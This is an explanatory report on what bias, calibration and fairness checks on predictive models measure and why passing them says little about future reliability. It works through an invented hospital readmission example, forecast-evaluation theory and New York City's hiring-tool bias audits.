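# Why passing in-sample bias checks says little about an AI system's future reliability

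## What do bias and calibration checks on an AI system measure?

Bias and calibration checks are statistical tests that compare an AI system's predictions with the outcomes that followed. Developers run them before releasing a system, and auditors run them on systems others have built. The usual checks measure whether a system's errors average to zero, whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and whether the system errs as often for one group of people as for another. Economists have run similar tests on forecasts of inflation and output since the 1960s. All these tests require recorded outcomes, but the people who rely on the system care about its errors on future cases.

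This section uses an invented example to define the checks. A hospital's analysts build a model that estimates each discharged patient's probability of an unplanned return within 30 days. They fit it to last year's records. In March they test it on 1,000 patients from the same records whom they had left out of the fitting, and it passes every check. From June onwards, nurses phone the patients with the highest estimates within a week of discharge. By then the flu season is over, a nearby clinic has closed and one ward sends people home a day earlier than it used to. How much the March results can show about the model's reliability in June depends first on what the checks measure.

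To keep the sums short, suppose that the model only ever issues one of four probabilities. The March results look like this:

| Stated probability | Patients | Returns predicted | Returns observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 16 | 4% |
| 15% | 300 | 45 | 48 | 16% |
| 25% | 200 | 50 | 54 | 27% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 42 | 42% |
| All | 1,000 | 155 | 160 | 16% |

### Forecast errors and two meanings of bias

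The forecast error is the outcome minus the prediction, e = y − f. At the hospital, y is 1 if a patient returns and 0 otherwise, so for a patient with an estimate of 25%, the error is 0.75 if the patient returns and −0.25 if not. Any estimate strictly between 0% and 100% leaves an error whichever outcome occurs, so the checks look at averages. Bias is an average error different from zero. A positive bias means the predictions were too low on average, and a negative bias means they were too high.

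In everyday talk about AI, "bias" usually means unfairness to a group. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes this meaning from statistical bias. It describes statistical bias as a systematic distortion, unlike random error, which evens out over many cases. Group bias is a difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people.

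A model can have either without the other. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 patients are women and 400 are men, and another model's errors average +2 percentage points for the women and −3 for the men. The overall average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so this model has no statistical bias, although it errs in opposite directions for the two sexes. If women really do return more often than men, a model without any statistical bias will select more women for a phone call, and a comparison of the two groups will show a gap.

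### Testing whether the average error is zero

The simplest check regresses the errors on a constant, e = k + ε, where ε is the rest of each error, and tests whether k = 0. The least-squares estimate of k is the mean error, and the regression also measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The hospital's model predicted 155 returns and 160 happened, so the estimate of k is 0.005, or half a percentage point. *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (Croushore, 2025) uses this test for economic forecasts.

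An average error of half a point could come from bias or luck. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) pointed out in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* that even a forecast with no bias in the whole population will show some average error in a limited sample. So analysts start with a null hypothesis, here that the model has no bias, and reject it only if the data would be surprising if it were true. The 1,000 errors have a standard deviation of about 0.35. Dividing that by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard error of about 0.011, or 1.1 points, which is roughly how far luck alone tends to move the average.

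The significance level is the rate of false alarms the analysts accept. At the customary 5%, a model with no bias would fail about 5 of every 100 such tests. The analysts reject the null hypothesis when the average error is more than about two standard errors from zero, which here is 2.1 points. The hospital's average error of half a point is well below this threshold.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a bias of a given size when that bias exists. If the model had a true bias of one point, a test on 1,000 patients would detect it only about 15 times in 100, though a larger sample would detect it more often. A "pass" therefore means that the analysts failed to reject the null hypothesis, which is much weaker than showing that the bias is zero.

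### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

An average error of zero can hide errors that cancel. For example, a cruder model might give half of the patients a 10% chance of returning and the other half a 30% chance, when the true rates are 15% and 25%. Its predictions are 5 percentage points too low for the first half and 5 too high for the second, so it passes the zero-mean-error test.

Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed a regression that picks up this pattern. They plotted outcomes against forecasts and drew the 45-degree line on which every point would lie if all forecasts were exact. Then they fitted a straight line to the points,

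y = a + b·f + u,

with u for the remainder, and tested the joint hypothesis that a = 0 and b = 1, in other words that the fitted line coincides with the 45-degree line. They put the forecast on the right-hand side because it comes first and serves as the predictor. For the crude model the slope is b = (25 − 15)/(30 − 10) = 0.5 and the intercept is a = 0.10. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too spread out: the high ones are too high and the low ones too low.

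The two tests can disagree, then, and a little algebra shows when. Averaging both sides of the regression gives

mean error = a + (b − 1) × mean forecast.

If a = 0 and b = 1, the mean error must be zero. But the mean error can also be zero for other values of a and b, as in the crude model, where it is 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0. Holden and Peel (1990) made this point in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, criticizing the habit of treating the joint test of a = 0 and b = 1 as a test of unbiasedness alone. The joint test may reject a forecast because its slope is wrong, even if the forecast is unbiased.

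The regression should not always replace the simpler test, because it can be inaccurate in small samples, as Mankiw and Shapiro showed in 1986. Croushore uses the zero-mean-error test for that reason. With 1,000 patients, the hospital can run both. Its March data give a = −0.011 and b = 1.10, with a standard error of about 0.12 on the slope, so the regression does not come close to rejecting the joint hypothesis.

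### The same idea in medical statistics

People who build prediction models in medicine rarely mention Mincer and Zarnowitz. They report a calibration intercept and a calibration slope, with targets of 0 and 1. The difference lies mostly in the scale. A straight line through yes/no outcomes can run below 0 or above 1, so statisticians work with the log odds of a probability, ln(f/(1 − f)), which has no such limits. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives the two equations:

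log odds of the outcome = α + β × log odds of the prediction, for the slope β;

log odds of the outcome = α + log odds of the prediction, for the intercept α.

The second equation is the first with the slope fixed at 1. It corresponds to the zero-mean-error test, and the first corresponds to the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls the pair "Cox intercept and slope". For the crude model above, the second equation gives an intercept of exactly 0 and the first gives a slope of 0.47, compared with 0 and 0.5 on the economists' scale.

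According to *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a calibration slope below 1 suggests that a model's risk estimates are too extreme, while a slope above 1 suggests that they are too moderate. A negative calibration intercept suggests that the model overestimates risk, and a positive one suggests that it underestimates risk.

Both methods test whether, among cases with the same prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction, or E[y | f] = f. Statisticians call this property calibration. According to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026), economists call it the "optimality", "rationality" or "efficiency" of a forecast, and most often test it with the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) develops a theory that covers both yes/no and numerical outcomes,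 and describes a calibrated prediction as one that a user can take at face value. There is essentially one notion of calibration for yes/no outcomes, but there are several for forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of possible values. Some of these are weaker than others, so anyone calling such a forecast calibrated needs to specify which notion they mean. Economists' long record of forecast testing is relevant to AI systems because it concerns this same property.

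### The calibration table and expected calibration error

Both regressions fit a straight line, on one scale or the other, but a calibration table doesn't assume any particular shape. Analysts sort the cases into bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, as in the March table. Real models produce thousands of different probabilities, so each bin has to cover a range. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, which also concerns hospital readmission, groups patients into tenths by predicted risk.

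Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the table into one number:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |observed frequency in bin m − average prediction in bin m|,

where nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and N the total. The hospital's gaps are 1, 1, 2 and 2 points, and weighting them by 400, 300, 200 and 100 patients gives an ECE of 1.3 points. For classifiers that name an answer and attach a confidence to it, *Beyond ECE* (2026) sets out the common version, with the share of correct answers in place of the observed frequency and usually 15 bins of equal width.

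Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, chance variation pushes it above zero even when a model is perfectly calibrated. Such a model tested on these 1,000 patients would have an ECE of about 1.7 points on average, so the hospital's 1.3 is no evidence of miscalibration. An ECE quoted without the sample size is therefore hard to interpret. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that errors of opposite sign can also cancel inside a bin. If a bin contains equal numbers of patients with predicted risks of 10% and 20%, and both groups return 15% of the time, its gap is zero although every prediction is wrong by five points.

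Van Calster and colleagues rank calibration checks from least to most strict. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction match the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires a calibration slope of 1, which means that predictions are on average neither too extreme nor too moderate. Moderate calibration requires predicted risk to match the observed event rate at every level of predicted risk, and a model with a perfect intercept and slope may still fail this check. Strong calibration requires a match for every combination of patient characteristics, which they consider utopian.

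### Comparing groups

Checks for group bias split the test cases by sex, race, age or another trait and compare rates between the groups. The hospital's nurses phone all 300 patients with an estimate of 25% or more.

- *Selection rate*, the share of a group whom the nurses phone: 192 of 600 women (32%) and 108 of 400 men (27%).
- *False negative rate*, the share of returning patients whom the model placed below the cut-off: 39 of 100 women (39%) and 25 of 60 men (42%).
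- *False positive rate*, the share of patients who stayed well but received a call: 131 of 500 women (26%) and 73 of 340 men (21%).

US hiring guidelines offer one test of whether a gap is too large. Under the text in force in 2022, quoted by Schwartz and colleagues, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the hospital's analysts borrow this hiring rule, they get 27/32 = 0.84, which passes. Courts have also considered whether a gap is statistically significant, and US appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must also show that it matters in practice. The five-point gap in phone calls has a standard error of three points, so chance could account for it.

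The hospital could recompute selection rates on the first day of June because they don't depend on outcomes, but it would have to wait for the 30 days to pass before recomputing error rates. Neither comparison covers every kind of unfairness. Schwartz and colleagues mention that a test can have equal average performance across groups and still shut out a particular person because of a disability.

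### Which data the checks use

Analysts can run any of these checks on the data used to fit the model, on held-out data from the same source, or on later or different cases, and a pass means something different for each kind of data.

Passing a calibration check on the data used to fit a model can be uninformative. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) explains that a standard logistic regression has, by definition, a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on the data used to develop it. The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients that produce these values, so the model would pass even if the hospital fitted it to random numbers.

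Held-out data, such as the 1,000 patients in March, guard against overfitting, in which a model picks up chance patterns in the fitting data that do not recur. Overfitting makes predictions too extreme, which shows in the slope. The average error is much less informative here. Van Calster and colleagues call it irrelevant when the validation cases come from the original source, since the average prediction will match the event rate, but highly relevant when the cases come from elsewhere.

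From here on, "in-sample" covers both the data used to fit the model and held-out data from the same source and period. The March test counts as in-sample because its 1,000 patients were used to estimate the model's bias, and they cannot show whether that estimate holds in June. Many machine-learning researchers would call the test out-of-sample, which is correct with respect to fitting. In this report, an out-of-sample test uses cases that played no part in fitting the model or estimating its bias, preferably later ones. Deployment, the use of the system on real cases after release, supplies such cases whether or not anybody tests on them.

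Economists use "in-sample" in another sense, for the common practice of estimating a forecaster's bias over the full record, including later years. Webb (1987), in *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, objected that this gives the analyst information the forecaster lacked, because nobody could have computed the bias coefficients until after the forecasts were out. An out-of-sample test uses only the data available at the time of each forecast. Croushore describes one version, in which the analyst estimates the bias from the surveys of 1971 to 1975, uses it to correct the forecast for the first quarter of 1976, then moves everything forward by a quarter and repeats.

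Mincer and Zarnowitz wrote that raising a forecaster's predictions by the average past error will improve future ones, provided that the forecasting method and the process behind the outcomes stay basically unchanged. Economists call a lasting change in that process a structural break. At the hospital, the process includes the closed clinic and the earlier discharges. From June it also includes the nurses' phone calls, which are meant to prevent some of the returns that the model predicts.

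## Can a system pass these checks and still be inaccurate?

A system can pass these checks and still be inaccurate, even on the data used for them. The zero-mean-error test measures the average of all the errors, and a calibration check measures averages among cases with the same prediction. Accuracy also depends on how far each prediction is from its outcome, which an average can hide.

### Bias is only part of the total error

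Write b for the average error. Each error is then b plus that case's departure from the average, e = b + (e − b), and squaring gives

e² = b² + 2b(e − b) + (e − b)².

The departures average to zero, so the middle term vanishes when we average over all cases. What remains is

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors.

The square root of the mean squared error, or RMSE, puts the total back into the units of the forecast.

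Suppose the hospital is choosing between two systems that forecast daily arrivals at its emergency department. System A has no bias, but its errors have a standard deviation of 10 patients. System B forecasts two patients too few on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 3.

| System | Bias | Spread of errors | Mean squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 + 100 = 100 | 10 |
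| B | 2 | 3 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 3.6 |

Over 100 days, the standard error of B's average error is 0.3 patients, so a bias of two patients is almost seven standard errors from zero and B fails the test. A will normally pass. But if the errors follow a normal curve, B comes within five patients of the truth on 83% of days and A on only 38%. The hospital could also add two patients to each of B's forecasts, which would reduce its RMSE to 3 as long as the bias stayed the same. A's errors can't be corrected this way. Their scatter also makes the test easier to pass. If A did have a bias of two patients, the test would detect it in 100 days of data only about half the time.

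### Calibrated predictions that tell no case from another

For yes/no outcomes, the mean squared error is called the Brier score. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

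reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (oₖ − fₖ)²,

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (oₖ − o)²,

uncertainty = o × (1 − o).

Here nₖ is the number of cases given the prediction fₖ, oₖ is the observed frequency among those cases, and o is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. Reliability adds up the squared gaps in the calibration table, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is high when cases given different predictions have different outcome rates. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so no forecaster can change it.

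Suppose 20% of patients in a population return, and a model gives every patient a 20% chance of returning. Its reliability term is 0, because the predicted chance matches the actual rate. Its resolution is also 0, because it puts everybody in the same group. The Brier score is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, all of it from the uncertainty term. This model is perfectly calibrated, but it's useless to a nurse deciding whom to phone. The table compares it with two models that each split the same population in half.

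| Predictions | True rates | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 5% and 35% | 5% and 35% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.138 |
| 7% and 43% | 2% and 38% | 0.0025 | 0.0324 | 0.130 |

The model in the bottom row overestimates every patient's risk by five percentage points. On 1,000 patients it would almost certainly fail the zero-mean-error test, but it has the best score of the three because it better separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

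Siegert shows that the three terms are also differences between Brier scores. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. Reliability is how much the score would improve if each stated probability were replaced with the frequency observed for it, and resolution is how much better those corrected forecasts score than the base rate. The hospital's March results give a reliability of 0.0002, a resolution of 0.0149 and an uncertainty of 0.1344, for a Brier score of 0.1197. Perfect recalibration would lower that to 0.1195. The calibration checks therefore measured only the 0.0002 component. The model's Brier score was about 11% lower than that of a constant 16% forecast, and all of that advantage came from sorting patients by risk.

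The measured resolution can also be misleading, because chance differences between groups count as resolution. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* warns that the terms computed from a sample make the score achievable through recalibration look better than it is. If the hospital sorted its 1,000 patients at random into 100 groups of ten, the measured resolution would average about 0.013, almost as much as the real model achieves with four groups.

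The base rate can also be too easy a benchmark. Siegert decomposed forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a related score for numerical outcomes. The resolution was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but 0.043 degrees when measured against a simple forecast based on the previous summer.

### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose that half of the patients in each row of the hospital's calibration table have had surgery, and that at every stated probability they return 5 percentage points more often than predicted, while the other half return 5 points less often. The average error in each row is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0, so the model passes both the zero-mean-error test and the regressions. We could detect the crude model's cancelling errors from the regression slope in the previous section, but we can't do so here because the errors cancel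 at every stated probability.

The cancelling errors add only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the Brier score, but they matter for individual decisions. Among patients given a 25% chance of returning, the true rate is 30% after surgery and 20% otherwise. These errors cancel only while the two groups are the same size. If surgical patients came to make up 80% of discharges, the average error would be 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points, even though neither the model nor any patient's risk had changed. Errors can also cancel across two periods, as with some economic forecasts whose errors changed sign over the decades.

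One remedy is to check calibration within each group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) develops this into a requirement called multicalibration. In one of its examples, a lender's algorithm learns little about the members of a poor community and gives them all the same low probability of repaying. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community, so a check limited to a few large groups would not detect that its reliable borrowers are being denied loans.

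Multicalibration starts from a chosen collection of subgroups, each making up at least a share γ of the population. The subgroups can overlap, and they can be as specific as every combination of four recorded attributes. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if the following holds for every subgroup S in the collection and every stated probability v:

|v − average true probability among members of S given v| ≤ α.

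The formal definition exempts a small fraction of each subgroup, since some combinations of S and v contain too few people to check. The algorithm for building such a predictor looks for a subgroup and a stated probability that violate the condition, shifts those predictions towards the observed rate, and repeats until it finds no more violations.

The required sample size grows at most in proportion to log(number of subgroups)/(α^5.5 × γ^1.5). Going from a thousand subgroups to a million doubles this bound, while halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy much. For any reference set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has a mean squared distance from the true probabilities less than 6α above that of the best predictor in the set.

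They prefer this to requiring equal error rates, and explain why with a weather example. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. If we count any forecast above 50% as a prediction of rain, the false positive rate is 100% in A, because both dry days were predicted to be rainy, and 0% in B. The forecasts were still as good as the available information allowed, so a gap in error rates doesn't by itself show that the predictions were careless.

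Multicalibration would cover the hospital's surgical patients if the records showed who had surgery and the analysts included those patients as a subgroup in the collection. It doesn't protect subgroups that are smaller than γ or missing from the collection. The guarantee extends to people outside the sample only if they come from the same population, so a model that was multicalibrated on last year's discharges could still be wrong about patients who used the clinic that has since closed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add that the method doesn't address unfairness already in the data.

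### Passing without any knowledge of the process

A forecaster can pass some of these tests without knowing anything about what produces the outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple way to pass the zero-mean-error test when forecasting rain. Each day, the forecaster compares the average forecast so far with the share of days on which it rained. The next forecast is 100% if the average is too low, 0% if it is too high, and 50% if the two are equal.

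After the first day, this means forecasting with complete certainty that tomorrow will be like today. Each forecast equals the previous day's outcome, so the errors almost cancel, and their sum is always half a day in one direction or the other. After 100 days, the average error is half a percentage point, however often it rains. If rain were as random as a coin toss, these forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.5, twice as bad as always forecasting 50%.

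That recipe would usually fail a calibration check, because some days given a 100% chance of rain will be dry. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can pass that check too. It treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses, because the opponent can choose rain whenever the rule gives a chance below 50% and a dry day otherwise. Every stated probability is then at least 50 percentage points from the observed frequency. But a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can bring the stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired in the long run, for any sequence of outcomes.

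Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey, *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version. Suppose the forecaster may use only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and is penalized by the calibration score, the reliability term from Murphy's formula. If Nature had to reveal its strategy in advance, including the odds behind any random choices, the forecaster could work out each day's true chance of rain and round it to the nearest permitted value, which would keep the penalty small. By the minimax theorem, which applies to games where one side's loss is the other's gain, the forecaster can do as well without being told Nature's strategy. So some randomized rule keeps the expected penalty small against every possible sequence.

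Stricter calibration checks don't solve the problem. Suppose two dry days and two rainy days alternate forever, and the forecaster always says 50%. The forecast is calibrated overall and on odd and even days separately, but it fails on days that follow two dry ones, which are always rainy. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that for any list of such checks, even an infinite one, some forecasting scheme passes them all on every sequence, so an ignorant forecaster can pass them. The 2011 survey contrasts calibration, which guarantees that forecasts will eventually agree with past outcomes, with a stronger property called merging, which guarantees that they will eventually agree with future ones.

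Sandroni extended the problem beyond calibration, also in 2003. His theorem covers any test that gives a result after a finite number of periods and is unlikely to fail a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are. An ignorant forecaster can be just as likely to pass any such test by using a randomized strategy designed for it. Olszewski and Sandroni proved a similar result for every test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, however much data the tester collects. The forecaster must know the test, or at least the probability that the tester will choose each of several tests.

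These results don't mean that the hospital's model is gaming its test. The strategies need feedback after each forecast, whereas the hospital fixed its model before March. They show that long-run calibration alone is no evidence of knowledge. They also depend on assumptions that a tester can sometimes drop:

- A tester can demand the forecaster's whole theory in advance, including predictions for situations that never arise. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that strategic ignorance can't beat, and it belongs to this family. Some tests of this sort may need an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.
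- Prior knowledge of the process can help, because the tester can then reject theories outside a certain class. Only some restrictions work. Requiring the chance of rain to lie between two fixed limits, for instance, leaves the ignorant forecaster able to pass.
- Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a task believed to be infeasible for ordinary computers.
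- Comparing two forecasters can identify the informed one if one of them does know the true probabilities. If neither does, both may pass.

A more practical response is to change the measure. Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* (2023) that testers looking for expertise should use the Brier score, because a forecaster can always make the calibration score small. Their remedy for a miscalibrated forecaster is to replace each stated probability with the average outcome on earlier occasions when the forecaster stated that probability. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score to the level determined by how well the forecaster sorts cases, but it can't improve the sorting.

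Calibration still has a practical benefit. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the calibration score, computed with the user's gains and losses, equals the user's regret from acting on the forecasts as stated. Someone who acted on calibrated forecasts would have gained nothing on average by treating every "25%" as some other number, though they might have done much better with a forecaster who could distinguish among those cases.

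### When a biased forecast is the better one

When forecasting too low costs more than forecasting too high, or the reverse, the best forecast may be deliberately biased. Suppose the emergency department sets its staffing by system A's forecasts, and underestimating arrivals by one patient costs three times as much as overestimating them by one. The average cost is then lowest when arrivals exceed the forecast on only one day in four. If errors are normally distributed with a spread of 10, the hospital should add 6.7 patients to each forecast. This reduces the average cost of errors by 20% but makes the system fail the zero-mean-error test.

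The right amount of bias depends on how uncertain the forecast is. With a spread of 3, the hospital should add only two patients. Christoffersen and Diebold's *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* makes the general point that the best bias changes over time as the variability of outcomes changes. A model that issues probabilities can avoid the problem, because its users can leave the probabilities calibrated and choose a cut-off that reflects how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The nurses' cut-off of 25% makes sense if the burden of a call is a quarter of the harm it prevents in a patient who would otherwise return.

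Many economic forecasts fail bias tests, possibly because forecasters consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) studied 108 participants in a long-running survey of professional forecasters, each with at least 20 quarterly forecasts of US output growth in current prices. Ninety of them forecast too little growth on average, and 29 failed the Mincer–Zarnowitz test at the 5% level.

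Their alternative test uses a loss function that multiplies the squared error by α when the forecast is too low and by 1 − α when it is too high. An α of 0.5 weights the two kinds of error equally. The test estimates α for each forecaster and checks whether a single value can account for the errors, given the information the forecaster had. If the forecaster had neglected useful information, different pieces of that information would tend to imply different values of α.

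When the test treated forecasts that were too high or too low as equally bad, between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters failed at the 5% level, depending on the information included. When the test allowed one direction to be worse than the other, the failure rate was near or below 5% for most versions, about what chance would produce. The estimates of α were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. An α of 0.4 is not an extreme preference, since it means that a forecast that is too high is one and a half times as bad as one that is too low by the same amount.

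This evidence is weaker than it may seem because Elliott and colleagues used the forecasts themselves to infer how forecasters weighed over-prediction against under-prediction. They also caution that their test probably has little power with so few forecasts per person. A smaller survey that recorded forecasters' employers provides a little independent support. Academics, who have less reason to shade their forecasts, came closer to weighing the two errors equally than forecasters in banking and industry did, but the survey included only six academics.

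A poor forecaster can also pass when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. If forecasting too low is worse, the best forecasts will be somewhat high on average. But if the forecaster's careless use of information lowers the forecasts by the same amount, the average error is zero. Elliott and colleagues calculate that the standard test could miss inefficiencies as large as 3.5 standard errors in this way.

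## How large a bias can a check miss?

The hospital's model passed the zero-mean-error test with an average error of half a percentage point. A model with a true bias of two points would pass the same test more than half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the March results runs from −1.7 to 2.7 points, and the test would not reject any true bias in that range. The model may therefore be underestimating a return rate of about 16% by more than two points.

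### How many cases a check needs

For n errors with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average is σ/√n, and the 5% test's threshold is, more exactly, 1.96 standard errors. If the true bias is δ, the average varies around δ, and in 80% of samples it is higher than δ minus 0.84 standard errors. The test therefore has 80% power when δ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving δ = 2.80 × σ/√n for n gives

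n ≈ 7.85 × σ²/δ².

With the hospital's σ of 0.35, detecting a bias of one percentage point takes about 9,600 patients, and detecting a bias half that size takes four times as many. With 1,000 patients, the smallest bias the test would detect 80% of the time is 3.1 points, about a fifth of the overall return rate. Setting cases aside for an out-of-sample test leaves fewer for each test, which is one reason some economists prefer in-sample tests.

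To compare the rates of two groups, we add their variances. A yes/no outcome with probability p has variance p × q, where q = 1 − p, so

n per group ≈ 7.85 × (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂)/δ².

Suppose a system errs on 10% of one group and 12% of another. By the formula, detecting this gap requires 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056)/0.02², or about 3,840 people per group. With 200 per group, the power is only about 10%. An observed gap must then exceed six points to be significant, so the few audits that detect this two-point gap will overestimate it by a factor of at least three.

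Only the relevant cases count towards n. The hospital tested its model on 600 women and 400 men, but the false negative rates come from only the 100 women and 60 men who returned. The standard error of the gap between the two rates is eight points, so the true gap would have to be about 22 points for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Checking many groups makes bias harder to detect. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons and no true gaps exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lowering the significance level of each comparison from 5% to 0.25% reduces that chance to about 5%, but each comparison then needs 1.9 times as many cases for the same power.

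Whether a check detects a bias also depends on the test it uses. *FairTree* (2026) compared methods for detecting group differences on simulated data sets of 500 cases. A fluctuation test kept high power when the smaller group made up only 20% of the sample, while a permutation test had low power at every group size.

### How much a pass should change our minds

Bayes' rule turns power into evidence. Suppose a system either has a bias of a given size, with prior probability π, or has none. A biased system passes with probability 1 − power, and an unbiased one passes 95% of the time. The chance of bias after a pass is then

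π × (1 − power) / [π × (1 − power) + (1 − π) × 0.95].

The table starts from even odds, π = 0.5.

| Power | Chance of bias after a pass | Chance of bias after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

At 10% power, a pass lowers the chance of bias only from 50% to 49%. A fail is also weak evidence, because biased systems fail only twice as often as unbiased ones. If 80% of similar systems are biased, rather than 50%, a pass still leaves a 46% chance of bias even at 80% power.

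A check's power to detect a bias depends on the bias's size. A pass on a modest sample can make a ten-point bias very unlikely while barely changing the odds of a one-point bias. Auditors therefore need to report how small a bias they could have detected along with the result.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish checks of this kind. Since July 2023, an employer there may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the calculation. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor computes an impact ratio:

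impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, so the selection rate for women is 0.98 times the rate for men.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law sets no pass mark. Readers usually compare the ratios with 0.8, the four-fifths benchmark from US employment guidance that the hospital adopted for its phone calls. Under that guidance, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

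That guidance may not last. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the federal personnel office removed it from its regulations on July 31, 2026. The National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, expected to take final action in November 2026 on rescinding parts of it. New York's rule has its own definition of the impact ratio, so the city's audits don't depend on the federal text.

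Suppose the most selected group has a known selection rate of 10% and a second group has 100 applicants. The second group's ratio falls below the 0.8 benchmark if the tool selects seven or fewer of them. A fair tool, with a true rate of 10% for both groups, fails this check about 21% of the time. If the true ratio is 0.7, the tool still passes about 40% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in the second group, these error rates fall to about 1% and 12%.

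Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that fixed thresholds treat a group of 10 like a group of 10,000, and propose significance tests instead. These tests raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the biased tools. In the example with 100 applicants, a significance test would flag a low selection rate only if the tool selected four or fewer. It would flag about 2% of fair tools this way and miss 84% of tools with a true ratio of 0.7.

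Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. If a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, it could reject everyone in a group of 20 and still pass the check. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that, at this rejection rate, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the data can show that the tool disadvantages it. A fair tool would reject all 35 with probability 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the most a two-sided 5% test allows in one direction.

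New York's formula adds another distortion, because the highest of several observed rates is usually high partly by luck. If a tool selects from seven groups of 100 people at a true rate of 10% each, the highest observed rate will average about 14%. A group selected at exactly 10% then gets a ratio of about 0.7. DCWP's examples include groups of four people, where one person's score can move a ratio from 0.67 to 1.00. The rule lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but sets no minimum number of people per group. It also lets them use test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but doesn't define that phrase.

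Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of these audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Chance could account for some of these. If six groups of 100 people all had a true selection rate of 10%, comparing each group's observed rate with 10% would produce at least one ratio below 0.8 about 75% of the time. A clean result is also hard to trust, because 83% of the audits lacked data on race or sex for some applicants. Where auditors disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the missing people belonged to the group in question. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others. A few audits used invented data, including scores from a random number generator, so their results provide no evidence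 about the tool.

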